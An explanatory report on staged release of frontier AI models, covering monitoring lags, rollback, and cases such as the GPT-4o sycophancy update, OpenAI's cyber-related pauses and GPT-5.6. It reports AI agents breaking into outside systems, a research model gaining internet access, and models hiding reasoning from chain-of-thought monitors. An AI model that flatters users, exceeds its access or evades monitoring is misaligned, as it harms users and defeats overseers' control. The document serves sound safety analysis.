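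Some things do need calendar time. If a model works unattended for a week on each task, it can finish only two tasks in sequence in 14 days, but twelve in 90. People also need time to investigate odd behaviour and repair safeguards. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared more than two months after the report, so a similar review would not fit into 14 days. Evaluators who already work inside the company could start on the first day. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic now has such evaluators from METR and other organisations. Two weeks may be enough for them to find frequent or obvious failures and give a first opinion.

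Neither wait can show how the model behaves when it helps build its successor, because that is the one use forbidden during the wait. For this use, which matters most, n in the rule of three is zero. A model might work honestly on ordinary software and still introduce a subtle flaw into the next model's training, and the flaw might become visible only when staff test that successor, long after day 14 or day 90.

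A company could learn more by following the wait with a small stage, instead of going straight from no research use to unlimited use. For example, it could let the new model do 1% of the research tasks, have people or older models check all of its work, and train a small test model on the results. The length of that stage should depend on how long it takes to train and examine the test model.

A fixed wait is the same for every company, and outsiders with access can easily check it. But a company can wait 14 days without testing anything, and the commitment that Häggström quotes doesn't require the model to pass any test on day 15. Anthropic's pause in public releases instead lasts until the company's misuse classifiers improve, so its length depends on a result, though the company still decides whether the improvement is good enough.

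## Monitoring what a step does

A holding period is useful only if somebody would notice harm during it. Evidence of harm from an AI model comes from several sources, which differ in which harms they can reveal and how soon.

### What a developer can watch

The lags in this table are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Detection lag | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that a filter blocks or flags | Seconds to days | Harmful requests that look innocent |
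| Patterns across accounts | Days to weeks | Attackers who spread their work over several companies' models |
| User reports | Hours for obvious faults, months for gradual ones | Misuse, and faults that users enjoy |
| Outside red-teaming | Days to months | How many real attackers there are |
| Incident reports | Weeks to months | Incidents that victims don't notice, disclose or connect to AI |
| Harm in the world | Months or longer | Which model, if any, made the difference |

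Filter counts are available first, but they are easy to misread. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter flags 95% of these along with 0.1% of innocent requests. It then flags about 1,095 requests per million, of which only 95 are harmful. If misuse doubles, the total rises by only 9%, to about 1,190, and a change in ordinary use could easily hide that increase. Human review shows the increase much more clearly, because staff who read 200 flagged requests at random would find about 17 harmful ones before it and 32 after. The count also changes whenever the developer adjusts the filter, so it makes sense to keep the old filter running in the background for comparison.

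Someone misusing a model can split a forbidden task into innocent-looking requests and send them from different accounts. Investigators can link the accounts through payment details, timing or repeated phrases, but only as far back as the developer's records go. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press as possible sources of news about an incident. For harmful manipulation, such as covert political campaigns, the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. User reports will contribute little to that monitoring, because people who fall for a covert campaign don't know there is anything to report.

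The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after release and passes its findings to developers, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI's experts could get past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time they needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Hours of expert effort are a good measure of a safeguard's strength, but they don't measure how many attackers would be willing to work that long.

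Incident reports often depend on outsiders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into computer systems at Hugging Face, and reports of similar incidents followed, some of them about earlier events. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) mentions that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May and that independent researchers discovered the attack only months later. A count of incidents by report date would have shown a surge after the Hugging Face break-in, partly because more people were looking. It is better to count incidents by the date they happened and to expect the figures for recent months to rise as more are discovered.

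### Why the first users mislead

Trusted early partners have contracts and reputations to protect, and colleagues who can see what they do, so they behave differently from the public and very differently from attackers.

Survey researchers correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the groups with too few people in it. A developer can do the same for ordinary faults. Suppose 90% of the first users are professionals, who meet 2 faults per 1,000 sessions, and 10% are hobbyists, who meet 8. The overall rate is 2.6. If the public will consist of 30% professionals and 70% hobbyists, the developer should expect

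0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 faults per 1,000 sessions

The correction doesn't work for attackers, because if there are none in the first stage, the developer has no misuse rate to reweight. Adding more partners won't supply one. If few problems appear in the first stage, the developer therefore learns a fair amount about faults but very little about misuse.

Early users can also make a model look worse than it is. Enthusiasts like to test the limits of a new model in its first week, so flagged requests may start high and fall as the novelty fades. A developer that changes its filter in the second week could easily mistake this decline for an effect of the change.

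### Looking for misuse on purpose

While access is still narrow, a developer can partly make up for the missing attackers by paying people with the right skills to act like them, for example through a bug bounty. These testers should attack the version that the public will get, with its safeguards on, even if the vetted partners are using a version without safeguards.

A bounty that nobody wins is hard to interpret, because either the safeguards are strong or the prize is too small. A criminal who can sell a working jailbreak for $100,000 won't hand it over for $10,000. The developer learns more if it records how many hours people spent trying and raises the prize until somebody succeeds.

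Paid misuse can also test the monitoring itself, as in the pilot example. For real misuse, nobody knows the true number of attempts, but a method from ecology gives a rough estimate. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the filter finds 40 cases of serious misuse, a separate review of accounts finds 30, and 12 cases appear in both lists. Then

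estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two methods together found 58 different cases out of an estimated 100, so both missed about 42. The estimate assumes that the methods find cases independently. In practice, both tend to find the obvious cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the developer should treat 100 as a minimum.

Expected harm from misuse is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average damage of a success. Bounties and people hired to attempt misuse can help estimate the share that succeed, but the number of attempts after full release remains a guess.

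### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on a small group of users, with favourable results. But the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations, and received some that celebrated hunger.

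OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before launch. The model generally did well on *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, personality and other subjects. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so they had little bearing on flattery. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one. In such tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

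Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent a long time talking to the model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but it had no launch test for sycophancy. It relied on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions.

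The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the *reward signals*, the scores a model is trained to increase. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably favoured more agreeable answers.

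The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The company had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then judged it partly by that approval, so adding users would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model. To detect the sycophancy, OpenAI needed a different measure, such as having reviewers read replies from both groups and score how often the model agreed with a bad idea. The test was also a poor guide to slower effects. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),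 OpenAI's first statement on the matter, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI also went from a small trial to all of its users in about a day. Releasing the update to 10% of users over the same weekend would probably have produced enough complaints to reveal the problem, while exposing a tenth as many people.

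Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, planned to give hands-on testing more weight, and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle changes in future. Announcements make user reports more useful because people who know that a model has changed can better describe what is different.

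The promise to act on testers' doubts is the most important of these changes, and the hardest to keep. OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly. Experienced testers will find something odd in most new models, and the next time they have doubts, OpenAI will again have to weigh them against encouraging figures.

### Ways to separate a step's effect from drift

An A/B test has a *comparison group*, people who stay under the old rules while others get the new ones. Random assignment, as in Apple's phased updates, cancels out drift. Developers can use this design to measure anything that happens to the user or shows up in the user's own account, including flattery, crashes and flagged requests. It is much less useful for measuring harm to third parties. A hospital that is attacked usually can't tell which group the attacker was in, and an attacker in the old group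 can open another account.

In a *staggered start*, everyone gets the new version eventually, but on different dates, and the people still waiting serve as the comparison group. Suppose flagged requests rise from 12 to 18 per 10,000 sessions among the first customers to get a new model, and from 11 to 14 among those who are waiting. The estimated effect is

(18 − 12) − (14 − 11) = 3 per 10,000

This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if the two groups began at different levels, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the new model. If the developer gives the model to several groups at different times, a coincidence is less likely to mislead the developer, because an unrelated event would have to recur each time another group started. The order should be random, which conflicts with the usual practice of starting with the most trusted customers.

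A developer that releases the model to everyone at once can improve its before-and-after comparison by projecting the earlier trend. If incidents had been rising by 5 a month and reached 110, the forecast for the next month is 115. If the actual figure is 130, the estimated effect is 15, whereas subtracting the previous month's figure gives 20. The method needs a long record, and it corrects only for steady drift.

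A before-and-after comparison is more convincing if it includes a harm that the release should not affect. For example, a model that finds software flaws gives little help to someone who bribes an employee for a password. If break-ins through software flaws and break-ins through bribery rise by the same proportion after the release, the model is probably not the main reason.

### The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026

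On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, on 3 September. Someone who knew only these two dates might blame Astra for the rise.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the NCSC instead attributed the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks" combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access. These frameworks are programs that direct an AI model through an attack, and they were designed for people who test their own organisation's defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the leading framework was Artex and that the NCSC named five others.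 None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that older open models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, worked well enough for many attackers. In one case, an attacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

This evidence makes the newest hosted models an unlikely main cause but doesn't rule them out. Resold access goes to some company's hosted model, and neither article identifies the company. Companies that run hosted models could search their records for resold accounts, but developers of open models have no such records.

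Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, so public access to it can't have started a rise that began in September. The timing is little help in judging Astra's effect, because the frameworks were spreading in the same period and frontier models in general were getting better at attacking software. In December the NCSC published a separate warning about that improvement, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

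None of the stronger designs is available here. Attackers can reach targets anywhere, so no country or industry can serve as a comparison group. Google's 13-day first stage was too short and too selective for a staggered comparison of attacks. A before-and-after comparison is possible, but its results depend on how investigators recognise an AI-assisted attack. The current frameworks produce a lot of conspicuous network activity and are easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future ones may be stealthier, in which case recorded attacks could fall while real ones increased. Other analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new tools for each attack, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

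Detection was also slow. Martin (2026) wrote on 3 November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements may not refer to exactly the same attacks, but they suggest a lag of around two months, even for a national agency and attacks that are easy to detect. A two-week stage in September would have ended long before the NCSC's report.

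Even perfect tracing would not show how many attacks a release caused, because some of the attackers might have succeeded without the new model. Suppose attacks rise from 100 to 160 a month after a release, and investigators trace 10 of the 160 to the new model. If 8 of those 10 attackers would otherwise have succeeded with an open model, the release caused 2 extra attacks. Comparing attacks before and after the release would give 60, and counting the attacks that involved the model would give 10.

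Each release can also have no effect by itself, even when the releases together have one. Suppose 30 attackers can each use either an open model or a resold hosted one, and either is good enough. Removing one model stops nobody, so the step effect of each release, given the other, is zero. Each developer could truthfully claim that its model made no difference, even though removing both would stop all 30 attackers.

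The public evidence is not enough to attribute the autumn's attacks to any single release. A company that ignored obvious signs of resold accounts can still be at fault for helping an attacker, even if the attacker had other options. But to decide on the next step, the developer needs to know how much harm that step would add, which can't be determined from national attack figures. It will learn more by tracing individual cases and checking what else each attacker could have used.

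### When the model itself is harder to watch

Much of the evidence so far concerns people who misuse a model. With AI agents, developers also have to watch for harmful actions that nobody asked for. They commonly use a *monitor*, often a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text an agent writes while working through a problem. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

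AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). Recent models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing down their reasoning. They are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and in simulated tests they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who did the research, write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the relevant properties are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

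A month earlier, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI had looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They studied two abilities that make a chain of thought less informative: solving problems without one, and controlling what appears in it. Models got better at solving problems without a chain of thought as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what the chain of thought contains. The researchers call these abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, the same progress that makes a new model worth releasing also makes it harder to monitor, and developers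 can't expect the problem to go away by itself.

Neither study shows that models routinely hide what they are doing. AISI tested whether models could control their reasoning when explicitly told to. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. The models also had difficulty sustaining that control over very long stretches of text. A monitor that reads reasoning may therefore still catch most misbehaviour today, but a developer running a staged release doesn't know how much it catches, and the share may fall with each new model.

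If monitoring catches a smaller share of harmful actions after a step, the step can appear to reduce harm when it has increased it. Suppose monitoring catches 80% of an old model's harmful actions and records 50 in a month, so the true number is about 63. The new model does the same amount of work, and monitoring records 40 harmful actions in a month. If monitoring now catches only 40% of them, the true number is 100. Actual incidents have risen by 60%, although recorded incidents have fallen by 20%.

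A developer should therefore measure the monitor's detection rate again for each new model before comparing incident counts. It can do this by instructing the model to take forbidden actions in a closed environment and counting how many the monitor flags. The result is only a rough guide, because a model following instructions may leave more signs than one acting unprompted, and models can often recognise tests.

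Weaker monitoring matters less when a person asks for help with a weapon, because a filter can read the request whether or not the model writes down its reasoning. It matters most when agents work for hours with little supervision, especially inside the company that built them. OpenAI has relied partly on reading its models' reasoning, and Wang and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. If a developer can't estimate what share of an agent's harmful actions it would notice, a stage with no detected harm is very weak evidence of safety. The developer then has to rely more on limiting what the agent can reach, for instance by withholding internet access or having a person approve every change to an important system.

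## Deciding to advance, hold or go back

At the end of a stage, someone has to decide whether to take the next step, wait, or return to an earlier stage. Monitoring figures alone are rarely enough to decide this, because a few incidents are often compatible with either a harmless or a dangerous release.

### Who has to prove what

A developer can advance unless the evidence shows harm, or advance only if the evidence shows safety. The two rules often lead to opposite decisions from the same data.

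Suppose a stage has 10,000 sessions, and one incident per 10,000 sessions is acceptable but three are not. A developer who advances unless harm appears will stop only if that many incidents or more would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the acceptable rate, which takes at least four incidents. A developer who needs proof of safety will advance only if that few incidents or fewer would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the unacceptable rate, which requires a stage with no incidents. With one, two or three incidents, the first developer would advance and the second would not, solely because they place the burden of proof differently.

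| Sessions in the stage | Rule | Advance with | Harmful releases that advance | Acceptable releases held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unless harm appears | 3 incidents or fewer | 65% | 2% |
| 10,000 | Only if safety is shown | No incidents | 5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Unless harm appears | 15 incidents or fewer | 0.2% | 5% |
| 100,000 | Only if safety is shown | 20 incidents or fewer | 4% | 0.2% |

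With ten times as many sessions, both rules make few mistakes. The rule that requires proof of safety even becomes slightly more permissive, because 16 to 20 incidents indicate a rate between one and three per 10,000.

Developers never get enough data on rare harms to settle whether a step is safe, so the burden of proof matters most for the worst harms. A developer who requires proof that a step won't cause a catastrophe therefore has to accept other kinds of evidence, such as a safety case.

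Whether a developer should advance or hold when the evidence is unclear depends largely on whether it can undo the step. LinkedIn's system recommended going ahead if the evidence was still unclear after a week, which is reasonable for a website feature that staff can switch off. Holding by default makes sense before a developer publishes a model's weights, which it cannot undo. Holding is also safer when monitoring is unreliable, because a developer who advances unless harm appears will also advance when a broken monitor misses the harm.

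### What to write down beforehand

People who want to launch can find a reason to excuse almost any result after they have seen it. They have less room to do so if they wrote down beforehand how they would respond. For one stage of a hosted model, the record might look like this:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Advance | At most two serious incidents in 50,000 sessions, and monitoring caught at least 80% of the misuse that hired testers attempted |
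| Hold | Any other result, including missing data, for up to four weeks |
| Go back | Six serious incidents at any time, one incident that could have killed someone, or a hold that has run out |

If monitoring detects 80% of serious incidents and finds two, the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.6 per 10,000 sessions. If that is too many, the time to object is before the stage begins, when nobody knows who will benefit from the figure.

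The time limit on holding matters because a committee that keeps reconsidering a release will eventually approve it. Suppose the committee has a 10% chance each week of mistakenly approving a harmful release. After ten weeks, the chance that it has done so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The committee can reduce this risk by reopening the question only when it has new evidence.

The record should also name the people who can veto the step. Suppose each reviewer objects to 60% of harmful releases and 10% of safe ones, and the reviewers judge independently. If any of three reviewers can veto, they stop about 94% of harmful releases but also 27% of safe ones. If a majority must object, they stop only 65% of harmful releases and 3% of safe ones. In practice, reviewers who work together and read the same report tend to miss the same problems, so extra vetoes add less protection than this.

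No plan covers everything that can happen during a stage. Staff should be free to depart from the plan to be more careful, since an unnecessary pause is usually easier to correct than an unnecessary step. They should have to give written reasons and get approval from someone who does not benefit from the launch before being less careful than the plan requires.

### Why companies lean towards advancing

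A company receives the revenue from an early launch but pays only part of the damage. Suppose advancing a week earlier earns a company $10 million and might cause $1 billion of damage, of which the company would pay a tenth. Leaving aside what customers gain, the step is worthwhile for society as a whole only if the chance of damage is below 1%, but the company can expect to profit as long as the chance is below 10%. Between those figures, a company that calculates its own interests honestly would still advance, even though the expected damage exceeds the gain.

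The revenue also arrives soon and appears in the accounts. Harm that the company avoided by waiting is not recorded anywhere, so staff who argued for a delay can seldom show afterwards that they were right.

Rivals add to the pressure to advance. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI suggested a set of common thresholds, at each of which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. It did not say where the first threshold should be or how to pass it. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary joint pause, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement with competitors may be difficult.

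Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he also thinks competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This gives companies a reason to adopt practices that recruits can see, but recruits often can't see a decision to hold a model for two more weeks unless the company announces it.

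Announcing a delay does not always lower a company's share price. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced delays 11 days after becoming a listed company on 19 November 2026. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a delay that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

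### What a rollback needs

A developer can go back only if it has a working way to cut off access and its users have something else to use. Even then, a rollback stops only the harm that depends on continued access.

The time a rollback takes is the total time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. OpenAI has worked on all three for its research systems. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room itself fails, frontier models in research stop producing output, which is safer than letting them run on.

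A fast switch does little if people hesitate to use it. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring noticed within 15 minutes that a research model had gained limited internet access. A person began looking into it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Cutting the last step to 35 seconds would not have helped if most of that time was spent deciding. The previous month, OpenAI had introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false. Either this alarm did not count as one of the most serious, or staff did not follow the rule.

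The rule is good because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A developer can also hold drills in which staff switch off a model without warning and time each part of the shutdown.

A few months after a model's release, customers may have built it into hospital software or customer service. If the developer has no replacement to offer, it will hesitate to withdraw the model, and withdrawing it will hurt some customers. The usual fallback is the previous model, so the developer has to keep it available, with enough computing power to run it for everyone. OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o to return to in April 2025, and the return still took about a day. Customers also have to prepare, for instance by checking that their software still works with the older model.

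A rollback works much better against harms that need continued access to a model than against those that need it only briefly. It can help when a chatbot is encouraging a user's delusions, or when a criminal needs the model's help at every stage of a fraud. But an attacker might need a model for only one afternoon to find a flaw in a hospital's software, then spend a month planning the attack. Cutting off access after a week does nothing to prevent that attack. A rollback also cannot recover stolen data or published weights, or remove programs that an AI agent has installed on someone else's computer.

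Developers can estimate beforehand how much harm would outlast a rollback by listing what a user could take from the model in a day. If the list includes something dangerous, they should treat even hosted access as partly irreversible and require stronger evidence before granting it.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update at the same time to all online Windows computers running a compatible version of its Falcon security software, and they crashed. The update was a small file describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

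CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had received it crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction. Some recovered after repeated restarts. For many of the rest, someone had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding a recovery key for the encrypted disk. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows customers' machines were back online.

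CrowdStrike's switch could not repair machines that had already crashed. Its Falcon software runs deep inside the operating system, where an error can bring down the whole computer, including the connection CrowdStrike would have used to repair it. An AI agent that manages a company's network could cause the same problem by damaging the systems that staff would use to stop it.

CrowdStrike had sent out several small updates of the same type that spring without trouble. This new type had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The earlier updates accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The July update was the first that made it do so. A checking program should have stopped that update but contained an error of its own. The earlier releases were evidence only about updates that did not use the last field.

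CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither practice applied to the small files that the company used to respond quickly to new attacks. Delaying those files leaves customers exposed, but a very short delay would have been enough here. Because the crashes were immediate, a first stage of 1% of machines for an hour would have revealed the fault while crashing at most about 85,000 computers.

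Afterwards CrowdStrike adopted staged deployment for these files too, starting with a small test group, called a *canary*, and widening the release as results came in. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive the files, added tests, and added a check that stops Falcon from reading a value that isn't there. The check fixes this particular fault, while staging also limits the damage from faults nobody has anticipated.

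### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI faced such a decision before it had finished its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

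OpenAI required proof of safety rather than proof of danger, since it acted on a rating it could not rule out without waiting to confirm it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems, attacked them in tests and extended its monitoring. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety.

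The largest planned training run remained on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI wanted to do smaller runs first to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend. This applies staging to training, with the size of the run as the measure of exposure. OpenAI did not publish what results from the smaller runs would allow the largest one to begin, so outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had met a standard or the company had just waited long enough.

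OpenAI also resumed its other work in stages. After a security incident in July, it had stopped all research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of job separately. Safety and alignment research moved to the new, more secure systems first. This order makes sense because that research can improve the evidence for later decisions.

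OpenAI wrote that these precautions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. Even so, the company began releasing Astra, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted, less than four weeks after first saying it could not rule out the Critical rating.

The second pause, after the September failure, lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated how one of them had reached the internet. It then blocked that route in two independent ways, so that a single mistake would not reopen it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also barred internet access during frontier training.

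On 22 October, three weeks after work resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The report does not give the severity of the weaknesses or the date the evaluators found them, so the findings don't show that OpenAI resumed too early. But fixing the cause of one incident is weak evidence that models can't break out in another way. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment.

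### Reviews between research, staff use and release

The reviews that OpenAI described in November, before a model moves from research to staff use and from there to public release, cover both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company can stop training or withhold the release. 日本時事新聞 summarises what protects people at each point:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
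|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Ordinary work outside those systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Use by customers and the public | Alignment, filters and later investigation |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies on isolating the model. Isolation ends when staff begin to use the model, which can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before staff use begins, the company tests whether the model evades restrictions and replays records of earlier programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. It also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public release will have.

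Evidence that a model could not escape from isolation reveals little about how it will behave outside, so OpenAI needs new evidence when the model leaves isolation and its main protection changes. Problems found during staff use then inform the review before public release. For that review, OpenAI also runs more tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

OpenAI has not published scores that a model must reach to pass a review. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can examine the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. This committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to protect the nonprofit's control, notes that the committee can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a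 delay twice and had often asked for more information before its final review. Its veto is therefore more than a formality, although its members still belong to OpenAI's own organisation.

### GPT-5.6 and the executive order of 2 June

In June 2026, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls it the first request of its kind before a launch. Axios' source said the government made the request because the model's abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos.

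In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 fell below the company's Critical threshold. In trials on two web browsers, its strongest version, Sol, found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gives this as a reason for a staged release. OpenAI agreed with the government that the release should be staged, but disagreed about who should decide on the stages.

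The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had shown the model to the government for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected to need government approval customer by customer. OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems, and said it should not become the long-term default. It accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broad release.

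Government experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that the model would be available to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* cites a source who said the administration had cleared the company to proceed.

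A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Officially, the government had only made a request. But in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw both. A company will find it hard to refuse a request when it has just seen this happen to a rival.

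The official based the denial on an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June. The order told federal agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to powerful new models, for up to 30 days before a broader release. It also rules out compulsory licences or advance approval. By August, the government was to have a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models".

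Under this arrangement, the government can test a model and advise, but the company can go ahead once the time limit passes, whatever the tests found. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who wants a delay. GPT-5.6 was released before the framework existed, and for 13 days the burden was closer to the reverse, because each customer needed the government's approval to get access.

Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who called the government's recent measures "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, criticised the system as informal and lacking consistent rules or transparency. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company over another, and a rejected company could not challenge them.

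The arrangement also makes it unclear who is responsible. OpenAI limited access because the government asked, and the government says every decision was OpenAI's. If the wider release had led to a serious attack, each could have blamed the other.

OpenAI wanted to know how often its filters blocked legitimate work, and a preview with 20 companies working on real projects could show that quickly. Because the companies were vetted partners, the preview could show little about misuse. That evidence had to come from government testers, outside experts and automated attacks that OpenAI ran on its own safeguards, using over 700,000 GPU hours.

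### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced three restrictions at Anthropic. They apply to different stages and have different conditions, though some news reports conflated them.

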